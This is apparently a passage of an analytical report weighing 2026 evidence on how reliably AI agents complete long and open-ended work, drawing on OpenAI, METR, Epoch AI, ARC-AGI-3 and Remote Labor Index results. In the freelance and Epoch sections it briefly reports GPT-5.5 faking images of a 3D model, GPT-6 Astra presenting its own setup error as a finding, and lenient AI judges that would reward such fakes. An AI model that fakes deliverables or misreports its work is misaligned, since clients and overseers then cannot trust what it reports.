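The rise since March may not be entirely due to better agents. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices of what to delegate could both explain the improvement. The success rate could also understate agents' progress if staff who come to trust an agent give it harder problems of the same length.

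The scoring method also adds some uncertainty. For an earlier set of figures, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It changed its method for the November comparison, so the two sets aren't exactly comparable.

The September report also shows why it matters whether agents succeed unaided. In it, OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours. Both statements can be true because an agent that needs an occasional correction is still useful as an intern, though it can't be left to run a routine process overnight.

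Why would researchers use agents heavily if they fail on most tasks of this length? Checking is often much quicker than doing. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an agent completes it with probability p, and checking the result takes c hours. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, the expected time is

c + (1 − p) × T

Delegating a task to an agent saves time when checking the result takes less time than the agent's chance of success multiplied by the time a person would need to do the task. For a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success, checking must take less than about 1 hour 23 minutes. At a 25% chance, the limit is 45 minutes. This calculation assumes that the person notices every failure. If a mistake can go unnoticed and do damage, even a much more reliable agent may not be worth using.

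OpenAI's staff seem to find the agents worthwhile. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Interviewees at the company also complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI, which gives another example of what checking involves. The day after OpenAI released mathematical results on 6 October, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others.

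Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a smaller test at another workplace, Epoch AI. The organization gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two with the highest scores on its combined benchmark index.

### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's figures, along with similar ones from Google, to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He converted models' scores on Epoch AI's index into the METR time horizons they implied, then compared these with the two companies' internal horizons. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, were more than 110 times as long as either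 company's.

Naam also argued that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the charts predicted. For the best model available on 1 September, the conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. OpenAI's estimate is therefore about 12 minutes, close to the 16 minutes implied by the October figures above.

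One of the three objections Naam's essay considers at the end is that the index might not be the best basis for the comparison, and the 26.7-hour figure does look too high. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported was a 50% horizon. If the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is between 0.18, as for GPT-5, and 0.32, as for a constant failure rate, the matching 80% horizon would be about 5 to 9 hours, still roughly 25 to 43 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The ratio of 133 is therefore probably inflated, but the ratio of 33, which compares estimates for the same models, still holds after this correction.

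Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison. Naam used little of Anthropic's data because the company has published less about how its staff's agents perform. Anthropic's unreleased models could be much more dependable, but Fable 5.2, which it has released, was among the models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard.

The third objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it can't reach, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. If a fifth of requests were impossible at every length, no agent could exceed 80% success, however short the task. Removing those requests would raise October's success rates to 57.5% and about 44%, and the implied 80% length from 16 minutes to about 44 minutes. That change is substantial, but it would close only a small part of a 33-fold gap.

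Much of the gap could also come from whose working times the two organizations use. METR times skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to staff who know the systems, its 2.2-hour tasks might take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours, a range that includes METR's 27. The same conversion turns 16 minutes into 1.4 to 4.9 hours, just below the 5 to 9 hours expected at 80% success. But those multiples come from a small comparison on one organization's code, and OpenAI may not have estimated times this way.

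METR has never presented its horizons as a measure of whole jobs. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, and found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. Naam's criticism is therefore strongest against forecasters who extend METR's trend line and treat the result as the length of job an agent can take over.

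### Verdict

The prediction that agents could not become dependable *fell* at the reliability levels measured so far. METR finds that the length of tasks agents can complete with 80% reliability has grown along much the same trend as the length they can complete with 50% reliability. The share of multi-hour tasks that agents at OpenAI complete unaided has roughly doubled since March, though part of that may reflect what staff choose to delegate. Whether agents can reach the 99% reliability that much routine work requires is *untested* for all but the shortest tasks, because no benchmark has enough sound tasks to measure it.

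The prediction holds as a claim about a lag. In October, agents at OpenAI still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that their users chose to give them. The lag may be growing, but the evidence comes from extrapolated horizons, which a difference of a few percentage points would change.

Karpathy's forecast is *untested* because its date is about nine years away, though Epoch AI's result agrees with it so far. Naam's central claim that agents dependably handle much shorter tasks at work than benchmark charts suggest *stands*. However, the factor of 33 reflects both a real difference in reliability and differences in how people estimate the length of a task.

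## Open-ended work without a quick check of success

Several people predicted that agents would become strong at tasks where success can be checked quickly and stay weak elsewhere, because reinforcement learning relies on such checks. For example, an office can usually tell within a day whether an invoice is right, but it takes judgment to decide whether a research plan is worth three months of work, and the answer may not be clear until the three months are over.

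The most general version of this prediction is Jason Wei's 2025 rule that AI learns a task more easily when the result is easier to verify. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that progress had sped up, mostly in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it might not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that September, Marcus (2026) expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and the best performance in verifiable domains (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*).

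On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy said that people should think of an agent as an employee or intern they might hire, and that agents couldn't yet do such a person's work. They weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer well, and didn't remember what people told them. He estimated that solving these problems would take about a decade. He also said that coding agents had been no net help on his project nanochat. They kept misunderstanding its unusual code because they remembered too many of the typical ways of doing things.

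That complaint resembles an older argument by François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data. He proposed judging a system by how efficiently it learns something it hasn't practised. On this view, an agent trained on thousands of tasks may be excellent at them and still adapt badly to a new situation.

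Weak results on open-ended work could have several causes. Models may lack the ability, in which case their scores should stay low even as they improve on everything else. They may be able to learn the work but have had little practice because nobody could supply a reward. Their scores should then rise more slowly than on checkable tasks, and speed up once someone finds a usable check. Or the grading may be unreliable, so that different ways of scoring the same work lead to different conclusions.

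### Games without instructions

The most direct test of Chollet's claim is ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. It places an agent in an unfamiliar turn-based game with no stated rules or goal. The agent has to try actions to learn what they do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. People can solve all the games, and an agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who played the same ones.

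OpenAI's previous flagship model scored 7.8%. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra did far better in both scaffolds mentioned earlier. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track it. In one game, its notes recorded the direction a hub faced and the lengths of the moving parts, and matched each operation to a control.

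In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the other preserves its earlier reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

According to ARC Prize, both scaffolds manage memory and neither supplies a method for exploring, so the exploring seems to come from the model. The gap between the columns shows how much worse the model does when it has to decide for itself what to write down. In the standard scaffold, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum cut the cost of the test from $48,090 to $26,098, because the model needed fewer actions to solve the games.

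A scaffold can also supply a method. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition, in which systems run without internet access on limited hardware. The agent, built on an open model, tests each guess about a game's rules with a short batch of actions. It writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, so they aren't lost when its context window fills up. Nobody trained the model on the test games, and it has no learned policy for exploring. The best submission scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a single graphics card. Frieder credits the result to many choices in design and training, not to any one component.

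*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the competition's winner scored 72.56% in the final results of 4 December. Outside the competition, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a scaffold that preserves reasoning. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static puzzles, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

These results contradict the prediction that trained models can't adapt to unfamiliar situations, at least in small worlds with fixed rules. They are weaker evidence about open-ended work. A game responds at once to every action, so a wrong guess wastes a move or two, whereas a wrong research direction can waste months. Because a program can also detect when the player has won, developers could train models on thousands of similar games, and a high score might then reflect practice as well as adaptation. Astra's models of the games impressed Marcus, but he considered their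 robustness the key open question.

Frieder's agent is also relevant to Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 claim that models can't do most of a long-term employee's work unless they keep learning on the job. The agent learned new games through notes and context, without training on them. But its runs lasted hours, and Patel was writing about what an employee learns over months.

### Designing tests and judging arguments

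METR's November 2026 tasks come closer to work that needs judgment. Kinniment and colleagues studied abilities relevant to AI research, which involves deciding what to test and which arguments to believe. In one task, models had to design new evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do), and METR's researchers scored the designs.

Published summaries of the outcome are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, or if the first statement covers a different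 batch of designs. The models have clearly improved, but their current level of ability is less certain.

Evaluation design is an example of work whose quality shows only later. A test may look sensible until several models have taken it and someone discovers that they can cheat or that a tenth of the questions have no right answer. People make these mistakes too, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. A reward based on how a test looks at first would leave out much of what makes it good.

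In another of METR's tasks, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In September, METR (2026) had used a set of rated conceptual arguments to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. Such arguments have no answer key, so a test has to use someone's ratings as the standard. A model can then lose marks for poor judgment or for reasonably disagreeing with the raters, and the score alone doesn't show which.

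METR saw a similar contrast within a single model. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. One research task is thin evidence, but the model's weakness was in choosing what to aim for, and a software task with a test suite already defines the goal.

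### A research group's own work

Epoch AI looked for the same weakness in ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model.

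A score of 65% can be much further from acceptable work than it sounds. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each one 65% of the time, it would meet all ten only about once in 74 attempts. Real requirements aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models earned much of their credit on the easier ones. For example, the models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

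In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. There was evidence of a mistake, but no failed test or error message identified the faulty setting. Astra would have had to suspect its own setup, and it did not. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while a staff designer produced a clean and simple one.

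Overall, the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required them to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgment. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Hong tested in November, also fell short of the standard for an employee.

That last result looks slightly worse than it is because Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task before the October round. They removed it because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the group keeps removing tasks that models can do, the test will always consist of tasks that models fail, however much work agents take over.

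### Freelance projects

The longest record of agents doing open-ended paid work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025. It contains 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. A typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that they judge acceptable.

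新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) gives the scores up to July 2026. The last column of the table converts them into numbers of projects:

| Date | Agent | Automation rate | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 of 240 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 of 240 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 of 240 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 of 240 |
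| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 35 of 218 |

US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 before the model had attempted the last 22 projects. Even if it had failed all of them, its success rate would have been 14.6%, nearly six times the best score at launch.

The rise from October to July came partly from better models and partly from better software around them. The July agents worked in a new scaffold in which a second agent plays a demanding client. This critic opens the finished files, takes screenshots, compares them with the client's brief and sends back a list of faults, repeating the process until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety believes this loop allowed a larger budget to produce better work. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, while the others had $50, so its lead in July reflects a larger budget as well as a better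 model.

Taste explains only some of the failures. According to a reader's comment below the post by Hong and colleagues, work below professional standard accounted for 45.6% of failures in the index's early results, and incomplete or malformed files for 35.7%. A model that delivers half a video needs better command of video software more than better judgment. How long a project took a person didn't predict whether an agent could do it, although it does in programming.

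The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human reviewers with AI judges, which would have made the test much cheaper. The judges ranked the agents in roughly the right order but scored GPT-5.5 nearly three times as high as people did, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times as high. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its model. To notice, a judge had to open the 3D model in professional software, which AI agents operate badly.

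A judge like this would also be a poor source of rewards. GPT-5.5's true rate was 6.3%, so the judge must have accepted nearly 19% of its projects. A client would therefore have rejected at least three in five of those accepted projects, and reinforcement learning would have made the behavior behind them more common, including faking images. Karpathy's "dhdhdhdh" example is an extreme case of the same weakness.

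### What counts as an intern

In the same month that Karpathy said agents couldn't do an intern's work, OpenAI set goals of having an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called these goals "plausible", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. Its definition of an intern covers only well-defined research tasks done under human direction.

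The words "well-defined" exclude most of what METR and Epoch AI found difficult. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Many human interns also work on problems someone else has chosen. But Karpathy described an intern as a colleague who would remember instructions and learn the job, and OpenAI's definition doesn't require a system to do either.

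The two statements can therefore both be largely right. Agents that take on days of research contradict Karpathy's remark that they "just don't work", at least on well-specified tasks, but not his estimate that an agent able to fill the whole role is a decade away. The milestone is weak evidence because OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the measurements. The previous section's figures on how often OpenAI's agents finish without help are more informative.

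Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Anthropic's measures did not show that AI had lastingly doubled the pace of development. By contrast, METR had estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the interval around that estimate ran from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

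If METR is right, weak judgment hasn't yet slowed AI research much, presumably because people supply the judgment while agents do more of the other work. But METR acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could support several interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about it.

### Ability, practice or measurement

These models can evidently do some work that is very hard and takes a lot of exploration, so the evidence doesn't support a general lack of ability. Scores have risen wherever someone has repeated a measurement, from METR's evaluation designs to the freelance projects. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can explore and set itself goals without instructions. The AI proofs of long-open mathematical problems required finding ideas that experts had missed for decades, although a program can check the finished proof.

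Lack of practice explains more of the pattern. The same models do well on software that tests can check but poorly at choosing a measure of success. The critic in the freelance test seems to have helped by giving agents a rough check where none existed, as one would expect if the missing check were the problem. Large software projects, where agents write and run their own tests, fit the same explanation.

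Still, this is a correlation. Open-ended tasks also involve unusual file formats, unwritten house rules, or knowledge only the staff have more often than checkable ones do. A better test would train one model on a task such as evaluation design with careful human grades as the reward, train a copy for just as long on checkable tasks, and compare the two. None of these results comes from such an experiment.

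Measurement problems can't explain the whole gap, because human reviewers who compared each freelance project with a professional's version still rejected more than four in five of even the best agent's projects. But these problems do obscure the rate of progress. In June, METR's tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. To assess its successor in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an Anthropic staff member. METR supplemented this with its own tests, one of which was an open-ended research task. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks without easy checks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

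Poor measurement is also one reason models lack practice. A developer who can't easily tell good evaluation designs from bad ones can't reward a model for producing good ones. Better judges, whether human or AI, would improve both the scores and the training.

### Verdict

The claim that agents would be weaker where nobody can quickly check the result *stands*. In November 2026 the best models still fell short on Epoch AI's work and on METR's philosophical arguments, though they solved harder problems whose results could be checked. Little evidence supports a permanent ceiling, because scores on open-ended work are rising, partly thanks to scaffolds. These results fit Wei's rule but don't prove that the missing reward causes the weakness.

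If OpenAI's own measurements are sound, Karpathy's statement that agents couldn't do an intern's work *fell* for well-defined research tasks. His estimate that an agent able to do the whole job was about a decade away is *untested*, as is Patel's claim about learning on the job.

Chollet's distinction between practised skill and adaptation remains useful, but the prediction that trained models wouldn't adapt proved wrong on the games his foundation designed to test it. No one has tested whether these models adapt as well to a workplace, where the rules change and nobody tells them when they have succeeded.
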